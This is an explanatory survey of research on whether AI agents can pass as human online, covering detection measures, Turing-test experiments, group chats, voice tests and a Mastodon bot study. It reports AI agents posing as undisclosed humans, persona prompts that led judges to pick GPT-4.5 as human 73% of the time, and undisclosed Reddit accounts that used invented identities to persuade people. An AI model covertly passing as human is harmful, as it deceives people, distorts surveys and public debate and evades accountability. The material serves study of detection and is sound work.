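# Measuring whether AI agents can pass as human online

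## What it means for an AI agent to pass unnoticed

A large language model (LLM) learns from text and writes replies to whatever it receives. An LLM connected to tools and memory becomes an AI agent, which can act over many steps, for example by opening an account on a forum, reading the threads and posting in them. Definitions of "agent" usually include a degree of independence. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that the system work "with little to no human oversight". Covert blending occurs when such an agent takes part in a human online population without anyone recognising it as AI or disclosing that it is.

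An operator can use a persona prompt, an instruction to adopt a particular human character and manner, to shape how an agent comes across. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) describes one from a series of chat experiments that cast the model as an introverted, nerdy college student familiar with internet culture.

The same researchers list fraud and faked public support among the harms that can follow when AI poses as people. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) worry about groups of cooperating agents that infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus. Surveys are also vulnerable, since an agent that fills in questionnaires adds opinions that no person holds. It can also be unclear who is responsible for what an account does. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* covers an agent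 that added articles to the encyclopedia until volunteer editors caught it. Editors who find a mistake in such work may have no person to ask about it. Many uses of this ability are harmless, though. A language learner may want a practice partner who chats like a native speaker, and an agent that answers questions about tomato blight without being noticed may improve a gardening forum.

### One account, thirty days, no reports

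Suppose the last agent runs one account on the gardening forum for a month, posting four answers a day, and no member reports it. It may have passed as human. But members may also have suspected a bot and not minded because the advice was good, or hardly anyone may have read the posts. One account is also a tiny sample. Even if observers caught 95% of such accounts within a month, one in twenty would still go undetected.

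Calling an AI agent's account "undetected" means very little unless we know who was looking, for how long, and how often that observer mistakes real people for AI.

Observers differ in what they can see and what they expect. An unsuspecting member has heard nothing about AI on the forum and reads posts without looking for signs of it. An alerted member knows that AI may be present and does look for signs. A text classifier, a program that scores writing as human or machine, uses only the text. The forum's owner can also see login times, posting rhythm and connections to other accounts, and can judge the account as a whole instead of one text at a time (account-level detection).

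These observers can disagree about the same account. In an interview for Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, the journalist Evan Ratliff described staffing a small company with AI agents, which set up their own LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn does not allow bots and soon banned all of them except "Kyle", which stayed up for a while, kept posting start-up advice and gathered more than 300 connections. Ratliff thinks most of those people knew that Kyle was AI, but a test that measured covert blending by whether accounts survived would have counted Kyle as a success.

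In 2020 an account running on GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, posted on Reddit's question forums for more than a week, and some of its posts drew hundreds of upvotes, according to The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week*. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) reports that its rate of about a post a minute first caught the attention of a writer, Philip Winston, who then read the posts and recognised the style from GPT-3 text he had seen before. A reader who saw only one comment in a thread had neither the posting rate nor a recognisable style to go on.

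Hager and colleagues tested how well different observers could tell humans from AIs in 557 pairs of text conversations, each pair containing one with a human and one with an AI. The people who had held the conversations live picked correctly 54.6% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. GPTZero, a commercial detector, scored 89.4% from the transcripts alone. The people knew that one of their two partners was an AI and could ask whatever they liked. When the AI was given a persona prompt, their accuracy fell from 68.5% to 39.9%, so they mistook the AI for the human more often than not.

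Whether an agent passes unnoticed also depends on how long it is exposed. If an account runs a 2% risk of discovery each day, it has a 55% chance of lasting thirty days and a 16% chance of lasting ninety, even though the agent has not changed. A report that an agent went undetected should therefore state for how long, in days, minutes or messages. A result from a five-minute chat does not show that the agent would go undetected through a month of posting.

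In principle, more exposure should help the observer. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, a mathematical essay on detecting AI text, points out that extra text can never make the best possible detector worse, because the detector could ignore it. In practice, Hager and colleagues found no simple relation between conversation length and anyone's accuracy. People stayed near chance at most lengths, though there were few conversations at the longest lengths.

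The remaining item is a comparison with real humans, which stories about bots fooling people omit most often. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed undisclosed agents in three-member teams that worked by text chat on creative, ethical and analytical tasks. Afterwards, 786 participants labelled each of their teammates as human, AI or "not sure". They labelled 31.7% of the agents as AI, but also 27.6% of their human teammates, so general suspicion alone would have produced most of the AI labels given to agents.

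Even this design slightly overstates observers' ability to detect AI. Participants chatted without being warned that they might be talking to an AI, but the questionnaire then introduced that possibility. It is unknown how many would have raised it unprompted, which is the figure that matters for the gardening forum.

Whether an agent passes also depends on which humans it is compared with. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which seven AI-text detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. Those detectors are old now, but the problem extends beyond them and beyond second-language writers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) collects cases of autistic people accused of using AI for their own writing, including a professor accused over ordinary emails. An agent is harder to spot on a forum full of careful,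 formal writers than among people who type in fragments.

### Hard cases

Covert blending, as defined above, occurs when an AI agent is neither recognised nor disclosed. Some real accounts are hard to classify under this definition.

A person might write forum posts and have an LLM polish them. Schnell describes a range of such arrangements, from a writer who wants only the grammar corrected to one who rebuilds a machine's draft paragraph by paragraph, and finds no single boundary among them. The ideas, structure, wording and revisions can each come from a different source. Communities set their own rules. LessWrong, a discussion forum, tells contributors not to submit unedited or lightly edited LLM text and to vouch for everything they post. Reddit is less strict. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, finds AI-written posts annoying but has no plans to act against them, and wants only to make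 sure there is "a real, live human behind the accounts", as Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports.

Reddit's distinction is the more useful of the two for covert blending. Someone who reads the polished post, decides to publish it and takes responsibility for it is using a tool, even if a classifier flags every sentence. The text may well be AI-written, but that doesn't show that an AI agent runs the account.

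An account that a person and an agent run jointly is harder to classify. If the person writes on Monday and the agent posts unsupervised for the rest of the week, neither label fits. Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only, had the reverse problem. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that some 17,000 human accounts managed its 1.5 million agents, Euronews (2026) reported, and one of the most widely shared posts, a manifesto announcing the end of the human age, came from a man pretending to be a language model. The practical solution is to record whether a person chose to send each message, rather than classify the whole account. The share of a joint account's messages that no person reviewed then counts as covert blending.

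An agent can also pass unnoticed when it is labelled but the reader misses the label. Reddit marks permitted automated accounts with "[App]", and Social Media Today quotes Huffman's promise that a user who sees the label will know the other party is a machine. A reader who scrolls past the label may be just as mistaken as one who meets an undisclosed agent, but the operator has disclosed, so this is a labelling failure rather than covert blending, and the remedy is a better label. Platforms sometimes remove disclosed agents too. According to 404 Media, LinkedIn removed the profiles of at least two openly artificial "co-workers", one of which advertised that it needed no coffee breaks. A removal is therefore poor evidence that anyone saw through a disguise.

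In the last case, a human was mistaken for a bot. *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake* (Ammon News) reports that in November 2026 Google locked the developer Noah Dunnagan out of his account with a notice that it "might have been created by a computer program or a bot". Google admitted the mistake and said that its automated protections produce false positives in rare cases, but did not say how rare. Dunnagan had his account back within a day, but as Sharma (2026) observes in *A Google account ban just went viral*, he also had a viral post and a contact at Google DeepMind, while most people have only an appeal form. *On Being Officially Classed as a Robot* attributes a Reddit ban to the same kind of error, though the blogger may be wrong about the reason. Measurements of detection should count such errors, because an observer could catch every agent by also banning many humans.

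### Undetected, undetectable, persuasive

Three different claims often appear together in discussions of AI accounts. An agent went undetected if particular observers did not notice it was an AI over a particular period. Calling it undetectable is a much stronger claim, because it means that no available method could have identified it. Whether the agent was persuasive, meaning that it changed anyone's mind, is a separate question.

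The experiment by Yan and colleagues clearly separates the first two. Participants could not tell the agents from the humans, but a computer model could classify teammates with high accuracy using cues in the chat logs. Participants explained their suspicions by quick replies, smooth phrasing or a scripted feel, which had little to do with who was a machine.

Schnell gives the strict version of undetectability. Imagine that every possible text has some probability of coming from a human writer and some probability of coming from the AI. The total variation distance between the two, TV for short, is half the sum of the differences between these probabilities over all texts. It is 0 if the two sources write identically and 1 if no text could come from both. When human and AI texts are equally common, the lowest average error that any detector can reach is

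½ × (1 − TV).

With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2, the best possible detector still gets 40% of texts wrong, and at 0 it can only guess. These limits apply to any detector because they come from how much human and AI writing overlap.

The limit applies to only one kind of evidence, however. A detector given a longer text, or the times of the posts, faces a new total variation distance, possibly a much larger one. So does an observer who can ask questions and choose each one based on the last answer, which a program reading a finished post cannot do. A claim that an agent is "undetectable" must therefore specify the observer, just as a claim that it is "undetected" must. In practice, experiments cannot establish that an agent is undetectable, because they show only that the methods tried so far failed, and a different method may succeed at once. Hager and colleagues found that GPTZero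 scored only 59% on conversations with ELIZA, a simple pattern-matching chatbot from the 1960s, while two recent LLMs acting as judges spotted it every time.

Persuasion can vary independently of both. In a discontinued field experiment, researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum to see whether they could change people's views. The accounts relied on invented identities, which *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines in detail. The programmer Simon Willison objected that any success might show only that debaters do better when they are allowed to make up personal stories, whether they are human or AI. His objection seems right, so a high persuasion score is weak evidence that an agent passes as human. Yan and colleagues found a related result for trust. Participants in their teams gave supportive agents an average trust rating of 5.57 on a seven-point scale and contrarian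 ones 4.87, but they were no better at identifying one kind than the other.

### The measures

Most results on this subject can be expressed as two proportions. The detection rate is the share of AI accounts or texts that an observer labels as AI. The false-accusation rate is the share of human accounts or texts that the same observer labels as AI. Neither means much without the other, since an observer who labels everything as AI has a perfect detection rate.

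Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, can mislead because it depends on the mix of cases. In the study by Yan and colleagues, 56% of the teammates were human. Excluding "not sure" answers, participants labelled 54% of teammates correctly, slightly fewer than if they had answered "human" every time.

The base rate is the share of accounts in a population that are AI. It affects how much to trust an accusation that an account is AI. Schnell shows that the same detector's flags can be right 95% of the time or only 16%, depending on the base rate alone.

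Psychologists have a measure that avoids the problem of the mix, called d′ (d-prime). It captures how well an observer separates two classes, whatever the observer's leaning towards one answer:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-accusation rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area under the curve lies to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(16%) is about −1.

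Suppose a moderator looks at 100 agents and 100 people, and labels 60 of the agents and 40 of the people as AI. Since z(60%) is 0.25 and z(40%) is −0.25, d′ is about 0.5, a weak but real ability to tell them apart. A second moderator labels 60 of the agents and 60 of the people as AI. The detection rate is the same, but d′ is 0 because this moderator is just as likely to label a person as AI as an agent.

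The criterion c, a companion measure, measures that leaning. It equals minus half the sum of the same two z-values, a formula given in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), a study of people judging images. c is 0 for the first moderator and −0.25 for the second, where the minus sign indicates a readiness to accuse.

Yan and colleagues report a d′ of 0.117, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.257. The interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with pure guessing, but also with a slight ability to detect AI. The criterion works out to about 0.54, which indicates a clear reluctance to call a teammate AI, partly because "not sure" counts as not accusing. People can do better under other conditions. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), human judges evaluating answers from people and from OpenAI's GPT-5 reached a d′ of 0.77 in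 one task and 0.27 in another. For an unbiased observer, a d′ of 0.77 corresponds to catching 65% of the machines while wrongly accusing 35% of the humans, which is too inaccurate for moderating a forum.

Some experiments show the observer two parties at once and ask which is the human. Their scores need to be treated separately from scores for judging one party at a time. GPTZero classified 77.4% of the conversations in Hager and colleagues' collection correctly when it judged them singly, and 89.4% when it chose the likelier human from each pair. An observer who mistakes the machine for the human in a pair also mistakes the human for the machine, so both types of error have the same rate.

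## What Turing tests show about passing as human in conversation

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "can machines think?" with a test in which a judge questions two hidden parties. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), a study of imitating particular people, describes his first version. The judge exchanged written messages with a woman and with a man pretending to be a woman, and had to say which was which. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often.

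People often confuse this criterion with Turing's prediction that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. Turing was forecasting progress, and a machine could fulfil his prediction even if interrogators chose correctly in seven games out of ten.

Most researchers now leave out the man and woman in Turing's original game. A human witness and a machine witness each try to convince the interrogator that they are human, and the machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human.

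### One witness or two

Many experiments use a simpler two-party form, in which the interrogator talks to a single witness and then labels it "human" or "AI". *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) describes an experiment with 500 participants in which each interrogator questioned one witness for five minutes. The witness was GPT-4, GPT-3.5, the 1960s chatbot ELIZA or a person. Interrogators labelled GPT-4 human 54% of the time. That figure means little without the rate at which they labelled real people human, since they may have been inclined to answer "human" whoever the witness was.

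In a three-party Turing test, the interrogator talks to a human and a machine and has to choose between them, even if inclined to trust both. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, give two reasons why this format is harder for the machine than a test with one witness. The interrogator can compare the machine with an actual person instead of a mental picture of one, and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine. They also note that interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time in earlier three-party games with older LLMs.

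Signal detection theory, the source of d′, gives a rough size for the first advantage. If an observer's impressions of humans and of machines follow two bell curves of equal width, the expected accuracy with a pair is

Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ reverses the function z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The earlier moderator with a d′ of about 0.5 is right 60% of the time when judging one account at a time. Given one agent and one person side by side, the same moderator should be right about 64% of the time.

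The 2024 experiment avoided the three-party form because the machine's score in that form depends on who its human opponent is. If a bored human witness types "idk" for five minutes, the machine can win even if its own replies are not very convincing.

### What "cannot tell them apart" means

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, take a definition from cryptography to make the pass mark exact. A judge talks to one unknown partner. Half the time the partner is genuine, and half the time it is an imitator. The imitator passes if

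Pr[the judge answers correctly] ≤ ½ + ε

Here ε (epsilon) is how far above 50% the judge's accuracy can be while the imitator still passes. If ε is 0.05, the imitator passes when the judge is right at most 55% of the time.

The length of the conversation also matters, so ε can be a function of the number of messages. An imitator might satisfy ε = 0.05 over three exchanges but fail it badly over thirty. Mitropolsky and colleagues tested this with LLMs that imitated other LLMs, using a copy of the imitated model as the judge. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the Claude judge was right 40% of the time after one turn and 90% of the time with three or more. Extra turns only help a judge that can make use of them, though. When Gemini imitated a much smaller model, Ministral 8B, the Ministral judge hardly ever caught it, however many turns it had.

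Some imitators also questioned a specimen of their target beforehand. In the experiment that varied the number of questions, a single exchange was enough for Gemini to imitate Claude successfully every time. In other pairings the preparation made the imitation worse, apparently because the imitator copied quirks of the one specimen and produced a caricature. No humans were involved on either side, so the results are not direct evidence about people. But they do suggest that the description of a test should include its length and how much the imitator has seen of its target.

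The inequality limits how often the judge is right but not how often the judge is wrong, which is a problem for human experiments. A judge who is right only 27% of the time satisfies it, even with ε at zero. This does no harm in cryptography, because the definition has to hold for every judge in a large class, including one who gives the opposite answers and would be right 73% of the time. With one fixed judge, the inequality is never applied to that opposite judge. To claim that a machine is indistinguishable from people, we would want the success rate to be neither much above nor much below ½.

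### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

Jones and Bergen ran the best-known modern version of the three-party test. They released the results of the five-minute tests in a 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, and added a longer experiment to the journal version, published in May 2026.

The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each of the 284 participants played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side and typed in both. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the software delayed the models' replies in proportion to message length so that speed would not give them away. After five minutes, or sooner if they liked, interrogators chose the witness they thought was human,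 rated their confidence and gave a reason. They did not learn whether they had been right. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

The three LLMs tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. All of them received a basic prompt with the rules of the game, recent news and some facts that participants would know, such as their pay. GPT-4.5 and Llama were also tested with the introverted-student persona prompt. Jones and Bergen had picked that prompt and those two models after trying five prompts on seven models. The results therefore come from a deliberate search for a strong performance, which is the right choice for a study of what models can do.

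With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games and Llama won 56%. Without it, GPT-4.5 won 36% and Llama won 38%. The table gives the win rates and number of games by population, and includes the later 15-minute experiment.

| AI witness | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% of 107 | 76% of 147 | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | not tested | 59% of 150 |
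| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% of 108 | 65% of 139 | 56% of 151 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% of 65 | 42% of 76 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 26% of 53 | 47% of 70 | not tested |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% of 54 | 25% of 71 | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% of 60 | 27% of 73 | 17% of 95 |

ELIZA was included to check whether interrogators were choosing at random. If they had been, every witness would have scored about 50%, and a 50% score for Llama would have been uninformative. ELIZA won only 23% of its five-minute games, so most interrogators were paying attention. Among those who judged ELIZA to be human, one found it too sarcastic for an AI, and another did not think an AI would be so rude.

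The transcripts that Hager and colleagues later gave to automated judges came from the same games, so the low human accuracy reported in both papers is a single finding.

It is unclear how much credit should go to the model and how much to the people who wrote its prompt. Jones and Bergen argue that every system needs some instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model without a prompt. That seems right for anyone worried about misuse, since an operator can write a prompt too. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's press release about the study, Bergen drew the narrower lesson that the models could seem human when told how, but were less able to work out how for themselves. A later experiment in Finland suggests that this limitation may not have lasted. The researchers asked the model to write its own persona prompt and added only an instruction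 about length, and judges could not pick the model out.

### Which questions worked

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, and in half of all games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19% of games, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

Interrogators did better with less popular approaches. They were most often right in games where they said something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, or tried a typical "jailbreak", an attempt to override the model's instructions. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that training data contain a great deal of writing about falling in love or feeling the wind on one's face, which a model can use to answer such questions.

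Few people tried the odd tactics, and those who did may have been better interrogators. Nobody assigned the tactics at random, so the data cannot show whether the tactics or the interrogators' skill explains the results.

Interrogators most often based their verdicts on linguistic style (27% of reasons given), followed by the flow of the conversation (23%). The most accurate verdicts relied on how directly a witness handled questions and on what the witness didn't know. A gap in general knowledge was decent evidence that a witness was human, nearly the reverse of what Turing had in mind when he imagined interrogators asking about chess and arithmetic.

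Undergraduates were more accurate than the Prolific group with every witness. They could ask the human witness about the campus they shared, but they also did better with nearly all the other strategies. Age, knowledge of LLMs and frequency of chatbot use did not consistently predict accuracy in the two groups.

### Fifteen minutes

Jones and Bergen repeated their five-minute experiment with a 15-minute limit and no way to finish early. The 205 participants, all from Prolific, completed 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games (89 of 150), Llama won 56% (84 of 151) and ELIZA won 17% (16 of 95).

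Both LLMs passed again by the researchers' criterion. The drop from 73% to 59% can't be attributed to the extra time alone, because the model changed as well. Llama is the fairer comparison because it played both versions. Its win rate among Prolific participants fell from 65% to 56%, and a gap that large would arise by luck about one time in nine if the extra ten minutes made no difference. Within the five-minute experiment, interrogators also did better against Llama in games that lasted longer. Extra time may well help interrogators a little, but it didn't help them enough to beat chance.

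### A judge who reversed every answer

Interrogators facing GPT-4.5 with its persona chose the real human in only 27% of games. If they had reversed every answer, they would have been right 73% of the time.

Interrogators who could not tell the witnesses apart would score close to 50%. A score of 27% over 254 games means that they noticed a reliable difference between GPT-4.5 and the people it played against, but usually took it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human.

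GPT-4 made the same mistake when it acted as the judge in the experiments in *Beyond pass or fail*, where the mistake is easier to inspect. It saw pairs of short written answers, one from a person and one from GPT-4, and had to pick the human one. Its d′ was −1.11, which means it was good at telling the two apart but swapped the labels. It took the longer answers to be human, although length was the clearest sign that GPT-4 had written an answer.

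Jones and Bergen discuss the paradox of a machine that beats humans at seeming human. They answer that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, and that real people also vary in how well they fit it. If two humans competed, one might win most games through personality alone, and nobody would conclude that the winner was not human. Jones and Bergen add that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

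This is a good defence of the word "passed", but it gives less support to "indistinguishable", which Jones and Bergen also use. A person who beats most others is a single point within the human range. GPT-4.5 with a fixed prompt plays the same character in every game, so someone who runs a forum and meets forty copies can learn to recognise it.

Reversing verdicts only helps, however, if the interrogator knows when to do it. It works against GPT-4.5 with a persona, but against ELIZA it would be right only 23% of the time. Interrogators mistook the machine for a human in 479 of the 1,023 games, so reversing every verdict would have scored 47%, slightly worse than the 53% they actually scored. A judge with labelled examples could have learned when to reverse, but the players had only five-minute chats and no feedback, so they had no way to find out which of their instincts were wrong.

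### Why a score near 50% does not prove equivalence

Llama's 56% looks like a clearer case of passing than GPT-4.5's 73% because it is close to 50%. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, but a machine can easily meet this criterion in a small experiment. GPT-4.5 without a persona passed on Prolific alone, where it won 42% of its 76 games, because that rate was not significantly below chance. The 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 32% to 53%, so interrogators might have been picking the human two times in three.

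In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a three-party Turing test in Finnish in May 2026 with OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to fail because models see far less Finnish than English in training, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from formal written Finnish. Thirty-six people completed the game. Each questioned another participant and the model, compared their answers, and gave a final verdict after at least three questions. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

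Seventeen final verdicts were correct, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Excluding the undecided verdicts, judges were right 52% of the time, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 68%. These data are consistent with a model that nobody can spot, and nearly as consistent with one that people spot two times in three. Estimating a rate near 50% to within five percentage points would take about 385 games. Showing equivalence requires a different kind of test, with a margin fixed in advance.

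Even with more games, an average of 50% can result from skill and error that cancel out. The Finnish judges gave 178 verdicts, one after each question, and Segersven and Henttonen sorted these by the kind of evidence used. They scored each kind as correct verdicts minus wrong ones, divided by all verdicts, so that zero means chance. Verdicts based on known strengths and weaknesses of LLMs scored 0.29, those based on signs of a personal self, with memories and tastes, scored 0.14, and those based on language scored −0.35.

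Colloquial Finnish misled the judges most. In 23 verdicts a judge cited it as a sign of a human, and only two of those verdicts were correct. The judges were using a rule that works on human impostors. In earlier imitation games of this kind, where people pretended to belong to another group, language had been the most reliable giveaway.

*Beyond pass or fail* distinguishes two explanations for a score at chance. In a failure of encoding, the texts contain nothing that separates the sources, so no observer could do better. In a failure of readout, the difference is there but the judge misses it. People were worse at spotting GPT-5 than GPT-4, with d′ in the two tasks falling from 1.36 and 1.10 to 0.77 and 0.27. Yet a simple statistical model that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation still separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, down from 98.3%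 for GPT-4. Most of the human failure was therefore a failure of readout. These were single written answers about short stories, not live chats, and a persona prompt might have removed some of the cues. But a panel of human judges alone can't establish that a machine is equivalent to people, because the judges may be missing differences that are there.

### Why other experiments disagree

Other tests had quite different results, and in some the machines did much worse. The results differ mostly because the tests used different models, prompts, group sizes and media.

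*Human or Not?* (2023) is the largest of these studies, but is now mainly of historical interest. It reports on an online game that matched visitors with either a stranger or a chatbot for two minutes, and drew over 1.5 million players and 10 million conversations in its first month. Players were right 68% of the time. They recognised 73% of the humans but mistook 40% of the bots for humans, which gives a d′ of about 0.87 and a slight bias towards answering "human". Two minutes were therefore enough for people to do clearly better than chance, even though the bots had persona prompts and message length was strictly limited.

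Group chats provide evidence missing from one-to-one games. *The Turing Game* (Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) put two humans and a chatbot in one conversation. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) put four participants at a time in a chat room for three minutes. None of them knew how many of the others were human. Afterwards everyone, including the AI agents, had to name the humans. Seventeen people and 19 AI agents took part. The people were 72% accurate and the AI agents 47%.

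Di Maio and colleagues say that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans in the room and nobody else, which a random guesser would manage one time in eight. By that standard, an accuracy of 72% is excellent. But they also report a precision of 0.50, meaning that half of the participants given a particular label belonged to that class, and a recall of 0.66, meaning that people found 66% of that class. If the scoring was in fact per participant, a precision of exactly one half means that the number of errors equals the size of the class, so someone who put every participant in the other class would also have scored 72%. The accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that people had real ability, though the same figures imply that they did, with a d′ of about 1.1.

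The agents in those rooms were small, freely available models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters compared with Llama's 405 billion. They also behaved differently from the humans, who averaged 5.3 words per message. The agents wrote messages more than three times as long, posted about 3.5 times as often, and made about half as many spelling mistakes. Jones and Bergen's interface, where witnesses took strict turns and messages had a length limit, would have hidden much of this difference. In Segersven and Henttonen's study in Finland, the software also gave the model the length of the human's answer so that it could match it, which they acknowledge may have helped the model. In a real group chat, an agent gets no such help and also has to decide when to keep quiet.

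Machines did worst in speech. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems that listen and reply aloud, including voice versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They recorded conversations of 20 to 60 seconds and collected 2,968 judgments from 397 people, who heard the recordings but could not ask questions. Listeners judged the systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time. They judged real people to be human in 87% of English recordings and 70% of Chinese ones.

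Raters put the systems close to human level for logic and memory within the conversation, but flat rhythm and stress, weak emotion and the absence of "um", breathing and hesitation gave them away. Li and colleagues had removed many human recordings with interruptions, because the systems couldn't yet interrupt, and had discarded recordings in which a system said that it was an AI. Both choices favoured the systems. The listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time and the least familiar 64.2%, a difference that Jones and Bergen did not find in text.

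People have failed to beat chance under fairly specific conditions: a text conversation, a large model with a persona prompt, and a single interrogator with strict turns. Without the persona prompt, undergraduates identify GPT-4.5 most of the time. People also do much better than guessing when small models join a group conversation or when a model speaks aloud. It is unclear how much each factor contributes, because no experiment has varied them all while keeping the model the same.

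The tests with human judges also used older models, all released in 2025 or earlier, the newest being ChatGPT 5.2. Mitropolsky and colleagues included models from 2026, but used other models as judges and targets. The voice results in particular may be a poor guide to current systems, since developers are working to improve sound quality and timing.

### Paid strangers and short games

One fair objection is that these tests don't resemble life online. A Prolific worker talks to a stranger for five minutes, has no stake in the answer, and will never meet the stranger again. A member of a gardening forum may read the same account's posts for months, notice that it recommended two different cures for the same blight, and tell someone else. Jones and Bergen concede much of this and suggest games of an hour or more, expert judges, prizes for accuracy, and practice with feedback, any of which might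 raise the interrogators' scores.

The human witnesses are open to the same objection. They were paid strangers or students earning course credit, and some will have made little effort to come across as distinct individuals. GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time against these witnesses, but regular members of a forum, who share jokes and a history, might be harder to beat. The undergraduates' results weakly support this, though they still chose GPT-4.5 over their fellow students 69% of the time.

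In other respects the game is harder for the machine than ordinary online life. Interrogators were on the alert and could ask anything, with a real human alongside for comparison. Someone reading a reply on a forum usually has none of these advantages. Hager and colleagues similarly point out that the transcripts may reveal more than ordinary conversations would, because interrogators were trying to expose the AI. The people who struggled in *Beyond pass or fail* and the Finnish test were also on alert. The team experiment by Yan and colleagues did not warn participants, who could hardly tell agents from humans.

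The strongest remaining part of the objection is that the tests are short. The 15-minute games and the much longer Finnish ones show that the result does not depend on a five-minute limit, but each game is still a single sitting in which a model has to remember only what is on the screen. No Turing test has measured how ε grows over weeks of posts.

The experiments do, though, closely resemble brief text chats between strangers. A first exchange on a dating app, a question to a seller or a few messages from a new follower last about as long as one of these games, and people in those chats usually have less reason to be suspicious than the players do. For such chats, the evidence supports Jones's advice in the press release that people who meet strangers online "should be much less confident" that they are talking to a human.

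## Whether readers can spot AI accounts in feeds and threads

An interrogator in a Turing test talks to one or two partners and can ask them anything. Someone scrolling through a feed sees dozens of accounts, gives each a few seconds and rarely asks any of them a question. Unlike a private chat, though, a feed shows accounts together, so a reader may notice that six strangers in one thread all agree in the same cheerful tone.

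A false-accusation rate that sounds low can also produce many errors when a reader sees many accounts. At a rate of 9%, a reader who judged 200 people in an evening would wrongly suspect 18 of them of being AI.

Most controlled studies of reading tell participants that some accounts may be AI, and these participants probably look harder than ordinary readers do. Their scores are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well readers spot AI accounts on a real forum.

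### Four days on a private Mastodon server

*LLMs Among Us* (Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner, 2024) describes an early experiment at the University of Notre Dame. Its models are long out of date, but people still quote its main result. The researchers set up a private server running Mastodon, an open-source social network similar to Twitter, and created 30 bot accounts by running each of ten personas on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat. In each of three four-day rounds, about a dozen students discussed world politics with the bots, without knowing how many bots there were.

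The students could reply to any account, not just read its posts. The bots had no memory of earlier conversations, which should have made them easier to catch. But the students also had to play assigned personas, using the same descriptions as the bots, so they may have seemed less human than they would have as themselves.

After each round, participants received a list of half the accounts and ticked the ones they believed were bots. Across 36 completed forms, they classified 42% of the accounts correctly.

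That score is below the 50% expected from tossing a coin for each account, mostly because of how the form worked. Each form listed 15 bots and about six people, and every account that a participant left unticked counted as "human". Ticking nobody would therefore have scored 29%, and ticking everybody 71%. Most participants ticked only a few names, which is sensible if they assumed that most accounts belong to people, but it scores badly when most of them are bots.

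The published precision and recall for each model imply that participants ticked about 23% of the bots and 9% of the humans, which produced the 42%. These rates give a d′ of about 0.6. Participants had a weak but real ability to tell the two apart, and were very reluctant to call anyone a bot. If the form had listed 15 people and six bots, the same rates would have produced an accuracy of 72%.

A bot's persona affected how readily people spotted it more than its model did. The paper measures this with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number. Scores ranged from 31% to 36% across the three models and from 13% to 59% across the personas. The easiest persona to spot was an upbeat influencer addressing young voters, and the two hardest were a journalist who joked about pop culture and a combative environmental campaigner. Persona scores would vary more than model scores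 anyway, because each covers only three bots while each model's score averages over ten, but that probably can't account for a gap this wide.

Radivojevic and colleagues suggest that personas modelled on successful disinformation accounts may also be good at passing as human. The evidence is weak because it comes from only two personas, and the persona that participants spotted most easily was also modelled on such accounts.

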